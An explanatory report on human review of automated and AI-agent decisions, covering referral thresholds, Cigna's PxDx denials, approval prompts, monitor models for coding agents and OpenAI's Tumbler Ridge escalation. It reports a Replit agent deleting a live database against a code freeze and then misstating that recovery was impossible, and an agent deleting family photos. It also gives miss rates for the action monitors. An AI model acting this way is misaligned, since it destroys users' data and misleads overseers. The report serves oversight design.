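Suppose it costs the insurer $2 a day to keep a claim waiting, and 6,000 claims are already in the queue. With 20 reviewers, a new referral waits five days, which costs $10. The threshold falls from 90% to 1 − 30/200, or 85%. The system stops referring the claims it gets right 88% of the time and sends only the 500 hardest, so the backlog shrinks by 700 a day. Once the backlog is short enough, the threshold rises again. This counts only the new claim's own wait. If the new claim also delays later ones, d is higher and the threshold should be lower still.

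In one simulation, the penalty for an error was eight times the penalty for a review. When the expert always finished a case before the next round, the average referral threshold was 87.5% and more than 99% of the final answers were right. When the expert had only a one-in-five chance of finishing a case in each round, the threshold fell to 27% on average and accuracy fell to 77%. The system alone would have been right 68% of the time, so slow reviews removed more than two thirds of the accuracy gained from the expert.

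Rules that ignored the queue did much worse. On medical exam questions with the same slow expert, two such rules kept the queue full between 41% and 56% of the time. When the queue is full, the system has to answer the question itself, however doubtful the case. A rule that keeps referring mildly doubtful cases can therefore leave no room for a very doubtful one. These rules fell short of the best possible policy by more than 200 times as much as the best method that took account of the queue.

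The result depends on how much weight a company gives to waiting time. In another set of simulations, Saketos and colleagues made that weight a hundred times larger. The system then referred 23% of cases instead of 50%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. They also assume that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful in every case. Their formula takes the number of reviewers as given, so it can help a manager decide how to use 20 reviewers but not whether 20 is enough. If the threshold stays low for weeks, the insurer should compare the cost of the extra errors with the cost of hiring.

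### Learning only from referred cases

A system can use reviewers' decisions to measure its accuracy, but only on the cases it refers. This can make it overconfident about the rest.

Suppose the insurer's system is right on 80% of claims for a new type of boiler. It refers the first five to reviewers, who agree with it on all five, which has about a one-in-three chance. The system now estimates its accuracy at 100% and stops referring these claims. It gets no more feedback, so the estimate stays at 100% even though the system is wrong on one claim in five. An estimate that starts too low usually gets corrected, because the system keeps referring claims and updates the estimate from the reviewers' answers, so the errors that last are mostly overestimates.

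Saketos and colleagues saw this happen when they tested a system that simply used its average accuracy so far. In 100 runs on the same set of maths problems, it did worse than the best policy by the equivalent of between 11 and more than 10,000 errors out of 100,000 questions. The runs with fewer referrals tended to do worse.

Their solution is to use a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the results so far. A system that is right 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting five out of five right, so the insurer's system should treat its accuracy on the new boilers as 55% and keep referring them. It would need 29 correct decisions in a row before the cautious estimate passed 90%.

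The insurer can also get feedback from random checks of claims the system doesn't refer. An overloaded team may be tempted to drop these checks first because no customer is waiting for them, but it would then lose its only information about those claims.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

A company can't simply lower its threshold where the law requires a person to decide. Unless it hires more reviewers, they have to spend less time on each case. The US health insurer Cigna faces lawsuits over reviews that allegedly took almost no time.

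Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which the insurer covers the procedure. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 40,000 hours at eight minutes each.

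One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created the system, called PxDx, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many cheap claims because a review could cost more than the bill. Applying the threshold formula would lead to the same decision. PxDx lowered the cost of denying a claim by removing most of the review work.

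Cigna disputes this account. Its parent company, The Cigna Group, says PxDx automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials are less than 1% of all claims. It also says PxDx only matches codes and doesn't use algorithms or AI. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said it used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

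The approval figures don't establish how carefully doctors reviewed the denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case, Cigna also said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, but gave no alternative figure for how long this took.

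A fast denial can be correct if the policy excludes the test, but a doctor who sees only the codes has little chance of noticing when they omit relevant information. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to cover a man's $350 vitamin D test because it considered the test medically unnecessary. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found it justified, and Cigna paid.

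Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits, along with three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims PxDx had not evaluated. He allowed the plaintiffs to continue with two other claims, that Cigna breached its duty to members by not having a doctor make individual decisions and that it broke California's unfair competition law. He did not decide whether either claim is true.

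Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides signed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish their written arguments in March 2027 on whether the case can cover a whole class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### When nobody answers

Some referrals get no answer because the queue is too long or the reviewer is on holiday. An organisation should set a deadline in advance, and a default outcome that takes effect if nobody answers in time. The default can be to proceed with the action, refuse it, hold the case, or pass it to a deputy.

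| Unanswered referral | Safe default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $300 for an emergency plumber to stop a burst pipe | Proceed | The insurer risks $300, while waiting overnight could ruin the floor |
| A request from an unfamiliar device to send a claim payment to a new bank account | Refuse | The real customer can ask again with identification, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover |
| Permission to scrap a damaged car | Hold | Storage is cheap, and an engineer can't examine a scrapped car |
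| A hospital scan that may show bleeding in the brain | Pass to a deputy | A doctor has to decide within minutes, and every automatic outcome is dangerous |

The insurer can compare defaults the same way it compares thresholds. If the system is 80% confident that the policy covers the plumber, proceeding has an expected loss of $60, so the insurer should proceed if waiting would probably add $2,000 of water damage.

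A hold on a case needs its own deadline because delay can cause harm even when nobody has made a decision. A family without a working kitchen may suffer as much from a month's delay as from a refusal, and a held request for medical treatment can become useless.

Passing a case to a deputy works only if the deputy is available and has the same decision rights. If the whole team is overloaded, sending a case from one member to another only moves it to another queue. A hospital should choose a deputy from outside the group that failed to answer, and have someone phone that doctor.

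Defaults also create risks. If unanswered claims are paid automatically, a fraudster can submit claims on a Friday evening or flood the queue with doubtful ones. If they are refused, the insurer saves money by having too few reviewers. In either case no person has made the decision, so it may legally count as automated, even if the claim was in a reviewer's queue for a week. The insurer should record these outcomes separately from reviewers' decisions.

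The software must also enforce the default. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but not prevent the action, from an effective gate, which can stop it. If the insurer's payment software runs every night and pays any claim not marked as refused, it will also pay claims marked "on hold".

### What a referral should contain

A well-prepared referral can shorten reviews without making them less careful. If reviewers spend two of their eight minutes on each claim finding documents and working out what they need to decide, a better referral could cut the time to six minutes. Twenty reviewers could then handle 1,600 claims a day, which would previously have taken about 27.

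For the kitchen claim, the referral could begin with the question "Did this leak start suddenly?" It would give the amount, $3,200, and the reason for referral, quote the policy's exclusion for slow leaks, and link to the plumber's report, the photographs and the customer's account. The reviewer also needs to know the options, the name of a senior handler who can help, the deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers. To reduce automation bias, the referral could show the system's proposed decision and confidence only after the reviewer has made a first judgement.

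The referral should link to the original documents because a summary can be wrong. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation in which a Cigna nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Debby Day, a doctor reviewing the case, caught the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. A missing fact can be just as harmful. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims PxDx sent for denial didn't include even the patient's gender.

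### Signs of overload

Queue length is a poor measure of overload, because 1,000 waiting claims might be half a day's work or might include some that have waited for months. The insurer should track the age of the oldest claim and the share of claims past their deadline. The average wait for finished claims can mislead, since it leaves out those still in the queue. If reviewers do the easy claims first, the average may improve while the difficult ones keep waiting.

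Reviewers can be overloaded even when the queue is empty, and the time they spend on each case can reveal this. Suppose an insurer's queue is empty, but its reviewers now spend three minutes on each referred claim and override 6%, down from eight minutes and 17%. If the claims and the system haven't changed, reviewers are probably missing about 220 errors a day, worth $44,000. The insurer can test this by planting errors or having some confirmed claims reviewed again.

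The override rate also needs to be compared with the referral threshold. When a long queue makes the insurer refer only its 500 hardest claims, careful reviewers should override about 32% of them. If the rate stays at 17%, the reviewers may be missing nearly half of the errors.

Time per case stops being a useful warning if managers turn it into a target. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Day, who worked on other reviews, told Rucker and Armstrong that she kept finding mistakes in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part. She said her bosses nevertheless put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

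## Approval requests from AI agents

A single AI agent can keep a reviewer busy. The insurer's system makes one decision per claim, but an agent fixing a fault in a website might read forty files, change six, run the tests and release the new version. If it needs permission for every action, one task produces dozens of approval requests. Most of these go to the person who set the task rather than to a separate team of reviewers.

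Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

A series of actions can do harm even when the rules allow each one. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that existing permission software checks each request separately. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send emails outside the company could leak the file by doing one after the other. To prevent this, the software has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. Tallam also argues that the software needs more responses than yes and no, such as pausing the agent, passing the decision to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, or changing, postponing or undoing the action. Tallam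 has tested the core of this design, but not the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

### How an approval request works

An approval request usually goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as refunding $180 to the card that paid for an order.
2. Software outside the AI model compares the action with the agent's permissions. It allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
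3. If a person has to decide, the software saves the agent's state, which includes the task, the steps so far and the proposed action. The agent can then wait for hours without losing its place.
4. The person approves the action, refuses it or changes it.
5. After an approval, the software carries out the action and the agent resumes work. After a refusal, the agent looks for another way to do the task, or stops.

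An approval should cover only the action that the approver saw. If the agent changes a refund from $180 to $280, it needs a new approval. The software should also check the facts again before it pays, because a clerk may have refunded the same order while the request was pending.

If an AI agent crashes after making a payment but before recording that it did so, its replacement can pay a second time. To prevent this, Jarmak describes software that records the intended action under a unique number before carrying it out. The replacement then tries again under the same number, and the payment system can return the earlier result instead of paying twice.

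### The Replit database

Telling an AI agent to ask for approval does not guarantee that it will, unless the software enforces the instruction. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells online programming tools. By his public account, he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

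Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to read. The agent still had access that let it delete live data, so the command ran without an approval request reaching him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without changing code.

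Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it works even if the model doesn't follow an instruction. Jarmak similarly argues, about a database incident in which the agent could reach both the live data and the backup, that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. A company should therefore keep backups where the agent can't delete them, whatever approvals the company requires.

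### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 500 complaints a day and normally pays out about $3,000 in refunds. The shop's software, not the agent's instructions, enforces these limits:

| Proposed action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the order, the delivery record and earlier messages | The agent |
| Refund up to $50 to the original card, if the customer's refunds over 30 days stay within $100 | The agent |
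| Refund up to $500 to the original card in any other case | A clerk |
| Refund more than $500, or refund a different card | A manager |
| Change these limits | Nobody, through the agent |

A customer reports that a $180 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the order, asks for a photograph and proposes a full refund. The amount is over $50, so the software saves the agent's work and sends a clerk the photograph, the price and the delivery record. The clerk notices that the photograph shows a different model and asks the customer about it. If the machine had cost $700, the software would have sent the request to a manager, and a clerk could not have approved it.

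The 30-day total sends a customer's third $40 refund to a clerk, but it doesn't protect the shop from an error that affects many customers. If the agent misread a notice about late deliveries and refunded $40 to all 500 people who complained that day, it would pay out $20,000 without exceeding any limit in the table. The shop could add a daily limit of $5,000, which would stop the agent after 125 of these refunds and alert a manager. That manager needs stop authority, because approving or refusing the 126th refund wouldn't fix the cause.

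### Approving actions, plans, types or exceptions

The shop chose to approve actions by type, with limits. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming the agent takes 20 actions per complaint and a fifth of complaints lead to a refund outside its limits. The times are invented.

| What people do | Requests a day | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 hours |
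| Approve a plan for each complaint | 500 | 2 minutes | 17 hours |
| Approve only actions outside the limits | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Watch the agent and interrupt when necessary | 0 | None | 8 hours for one supervisor |

Someone who approves every action sees exactly what the agent is about to do, but may not see why. Deleting a file, for example, can be sensible or disastrous depending on the steps that came before it.

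A plan shows the steps together, so a person can spot a misunderstanding before the agent acts. But the plan may leave out details, such as the amount of a refund, and the agent may depart from it when something unexpected happens. The software should treat an approved plan as permission for the listed actions only.

Approving actions by type takes the least time here, but it depends on someone having chosen sensible types. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the rules in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a command looks suspicious, the software can ask again even if the user has approved similar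 ones.

A supervisor who manages by exception has to notice a problem in time and be able to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways that people and agents fail to work together, cites a user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The paper also includes cases where a person recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control. A company should test its stop button before relying on it, and shouldn't manage by exception when an agent makes payments the company can't recover.

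### How people answer permission prompts

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

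Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more sceptical, writing in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are catching more dangerous actions.

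Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often than single commands. A 97% approval rate, like a low override rate, is what one would expect from careful users if nearly all the commands were safe.

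Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

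The testers had less to lose than developers working on real projects, because the test environment contained none of their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can work without interruption. Even so, requiring approval for every command would be a dependable safeguard only if real developers were several times more careful than these testers.

Many users have reduced approval prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for commands, often broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less oversight than one that requires it for only a few.

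Software can also remove prompts by learning from past approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that skips approval of low-risk plans for users who have usually said yes, but still asks about security-sensitive files. In its test, a simulated user with a 95% approval rate qualified for fewer requests. If real users approve 97% of prompts partly out of habit, such a system could count inattentive approvals as evidence of trust. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action and keeping a permanent minimum of required approvals, which limits the damage from that error.

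### Software that answers the requests

Anthropic has replaced most of these approval prompts with a second AI model that checks the agent's actions. In this "auto mode", Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. The second model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

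In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that the model allowed, so also asking a person to approve every command would have raised the total to only 943, or 89.6%. People might do better if they saw just a few requests a day, but the test did not cover this.

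Results on real mistakes were less reassuring. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the second model missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the model blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

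Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

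OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and has to ask before acting outside it. A separate agent can now answer these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with figures from OpenAI's own use:

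| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed by the second agent | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. The three that remain should get much more attention, but the person now depends on the second agent to choose them. In tests with artificial examples, the second agent refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving some commands, and that it can't guarantee security.

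### When the agent itself decides to ask

An agent can also stop because it is unsure what to do, even if no rule requires it to. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so most had more to do with what the user wanted than with danger.

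*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the opposite balance. It collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may have counted questions differently, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either study is wrong.

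In the same sessions, users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, usually by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. They seem much more willing to challenge a result they can see than a command whose effects they have to imagine, though unsatisfactory results are also far more common than dangerous commands.

Neither study establishes whether the agent asked at the right moments. Language models differ widely in how sure they need to be before they refer a case, so a company shouldn't replace fixed approvals for serious actions with an agent's judgement. The agent's questions are more useful for catching misunderstandings that no rule covers.

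The best time to ask also depends on how busy the person is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that compete for one person's attention. Each agent can search for the missing information, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. It can make sense for an agent with more independent work to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. The refund agent, for example, could ask a clerk about the coffee machine at once and check whether a replacement is in stock before the clerk replies. But if every agent asks early, the clerk's queue grows.

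### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026, and IMDA published an expanded version in May. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as guidance for organisations that use agents. The framework says people can't continuously oversee everything agents do, and recommends that organisations choose the points at which a person must approve an agent's actions.

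IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases. These checkpoints depend on the action and its context, not on the rank of the person who started the task. Newspapers reported that Amazon had a rank-based rule requiring senior sign-off, but the company denied it.

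Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For a complex task, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting the request. If the approval system fails or nobody is available to review the request, the software should refuse the action by default, although a refusal can do more harm than the action.

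IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may "forget". It also recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, to check whether human oversight still works. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be a more direct test.

The organisation remains accountable for what its agents do. In IMDA's example division of work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and how problems get escalated, product teams build and test the controls, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and its records should state whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than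 they have themselves, so if a clerk with a $500 limit starts the refund agent, the agent shouldn't be able to pay $700.

In one of the framework's case studies, the business software company Dayos combined these rules by scoring each type of internal IT request on how serious an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study doesn't report how many errors the agent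 made or how many the engineers caught.

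## Passing serious cases and repeated errors to senior management

A claims handler who overrides the insurer's system settles one claim, but some matters need more authority. For example, a customer might write about a refused claim and threaten to burn down a neighbour's house. The handler probably has no right to give the customer's messages to the police, and the threat can't wait in a queue for a week.

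Repeated errors are also a matter for senior staff. Suppose the system refers 60 claims for a new type of boiler in one week, and reviewers override 20 of them. At the usual rate of 12% they would override about seven, and chance would almost never produce such a large gap. But the insurer has 34 reviewers, so most of them see one of these errors or none. Each reviewer corrects the claim and moves on to the next, and nobody notices that the system is wrong about the boiler unless software counts overrides by type of claim and alerts somebody when the number is unusual.

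The insurer could set up a route for each:

| | Threat of violence | Repeated errors on boiler claims |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The senior manager on call | The system's business owner |
| Deadline | One hour | Two working days |
| Who receives it after a refusal or a missed deadline | The head of legal | The head of risk |
| What the recipient can do | Contact the police | Suspend the system for boiler claims |

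Sending a case to a named person is better than sending it to a shared mailbox, where everyone can assume somebody else has read it. A manager who refuses to act should record the facts behind the refusal and what new fact would change the decision. If the handler still disagrees, the case goes to someone who doesn't report to that manager and whose bonus doesn't depend on the system's savings.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

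Ann O'Leary (2026), vice president of global policy at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote to Canada's AI minister about how the company had handled a user who described gun violence. She wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to people, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

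On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

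OpenAI's threshold required the risk to be both credible and imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a careful reviewer could have believed that the user was dangerous and still found no sign of an attack in the next few days. Such a test works for emergencies but can miss a danger that develops slowly. It also left a large gap between OpenAI's two main responses. A ban stops one account, but the company then can't see what the person writes next unless it recognises a new account. OpenAI could have assigned someone to look for new accounts and reconsider the case a month later.

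The company has since loosened its criteria. According to O'Leary, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company didn't answer when asked for the exact date. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already decided not to report. An organisation that loosens its threshold for serious cases should review its recent decisions not to report, starting with those staff disagreed on.

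OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes the company's current escalation path. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It doesn't explain in the post who makes the final decision, how quickly, or what an investigator can do if a manager refuses.

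### Who decided not to call the police

OpenAI confirms that it flagged the account, had people review it, banned it and decided not to refer it to the police. Everything known about the argument inside the company comes from a Wall Street Journal report or from people suing OpenAI. Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the chats, some urged senior management to contact the police, and management declined. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, attributes the decision to the group of employees.

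The lawsuits contain three more versions. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the first suits, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the next group. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the Guardian's report on the province's suit.

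| Account | Who decided |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company, which has not publicly named anyone |
| The Journal, as The Decoder summarises it | Management |
| The Journal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises it | About a dozen employees |
| Families' lawsuits, April 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, against the safety team's advice |
| Witnesses' lawsuits, September 2026 | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or somebody under him, with approval from the chief executive, Sam Altman |
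| British Columbia's lawsuit, September 2026 | Altman and other leaders, against the safety team's advice |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He also denied that political or public relations concerns had played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. In his statement, he didn't name the person who decided or address whether investigators had recommended a referral.

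The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. The province's version cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's report. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't establish who decided not to alert them.

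A record made in June 2025, with the decision-maker's name, the reasons and any objections, would answer most of these questions. OpenAI may have such a record, but it might name only the person with formal authority, even if somebody else had the real authority.

### The lawsuits on 6 December 2026

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting sued on 2 September, and the province and the local school board sued on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports a total of 38 cases in that court. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

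The province wants OpenAI to pay for costs such as policing, mental health care and a replacement school. Its first claim builds on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist can have a duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI knew its user only through text, and the plaintiffs may have to persuade the court that the duty covers victims the user never named.

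They also have to prove that a referral would have made a difference. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It is uncertain whether the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have found enough to act on in June 2025, and whether its action would still have had an effect the following February.

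OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the cases brought by victims and families. It argues that courts in British Columbia should hear them because they concern that province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health treatment (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

On 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the user's chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should show more clearly what OpenAI's reviewers could have read, but not what they told their managers. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the company is challenging a separate order from British Columbia's privacy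 commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent.

### The case against a low threshold

If OpenAI reported every user who writes about violence, as people may want after the shooting, very few of those reported would go on to attack anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. The system flags 90 of those 100, and one in 1,000 of the other users. That means it wrongly flags about 100,000 people, and only about one flag in 1,100 is right.

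People can remove most of the false flags. In this example, the first reviewers escalate 80% of the flagged users who are planning violence and 1% of the others. Senior investigators then refer 90% of the real cases they receive and 10% of the false ones.

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the system | 90 | About 100,000 |
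| Passed up by the first reviewers | 72 | About 1,000 |
| Referred to the police | 65 | About 100 |

If each first review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine people. The police receive 165 names, and about 100 of them belong to people who weren't planning anything.

If the company lowers its threshold and sends the police every case that the first reviewers escalate, it reports seven more people who are planning violence and about 900 more who aren't. If one planner in five would attack, and the police would stop half of those attacks, the seven extra referrals prevent an average of 0.7 attacks. Some people would accept 900 unnecessary police inquiries for that, but others wouldn't, particularly if armed officers might arrive at the home of someone who was writing a novel.

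Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues more broadly against low thresholds in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He warns that they would expose users to police investigations "or worse" and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and files stored online, so it would cover nearly everything people write. He accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks the company should be judged on its process and whether it followed that process.

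In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on information about him, according to a news report summarised by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but a person can be held for nearly two months before a court decides what his messages meant. A company that makes a referral should send the whole conversation, where the law allows it.

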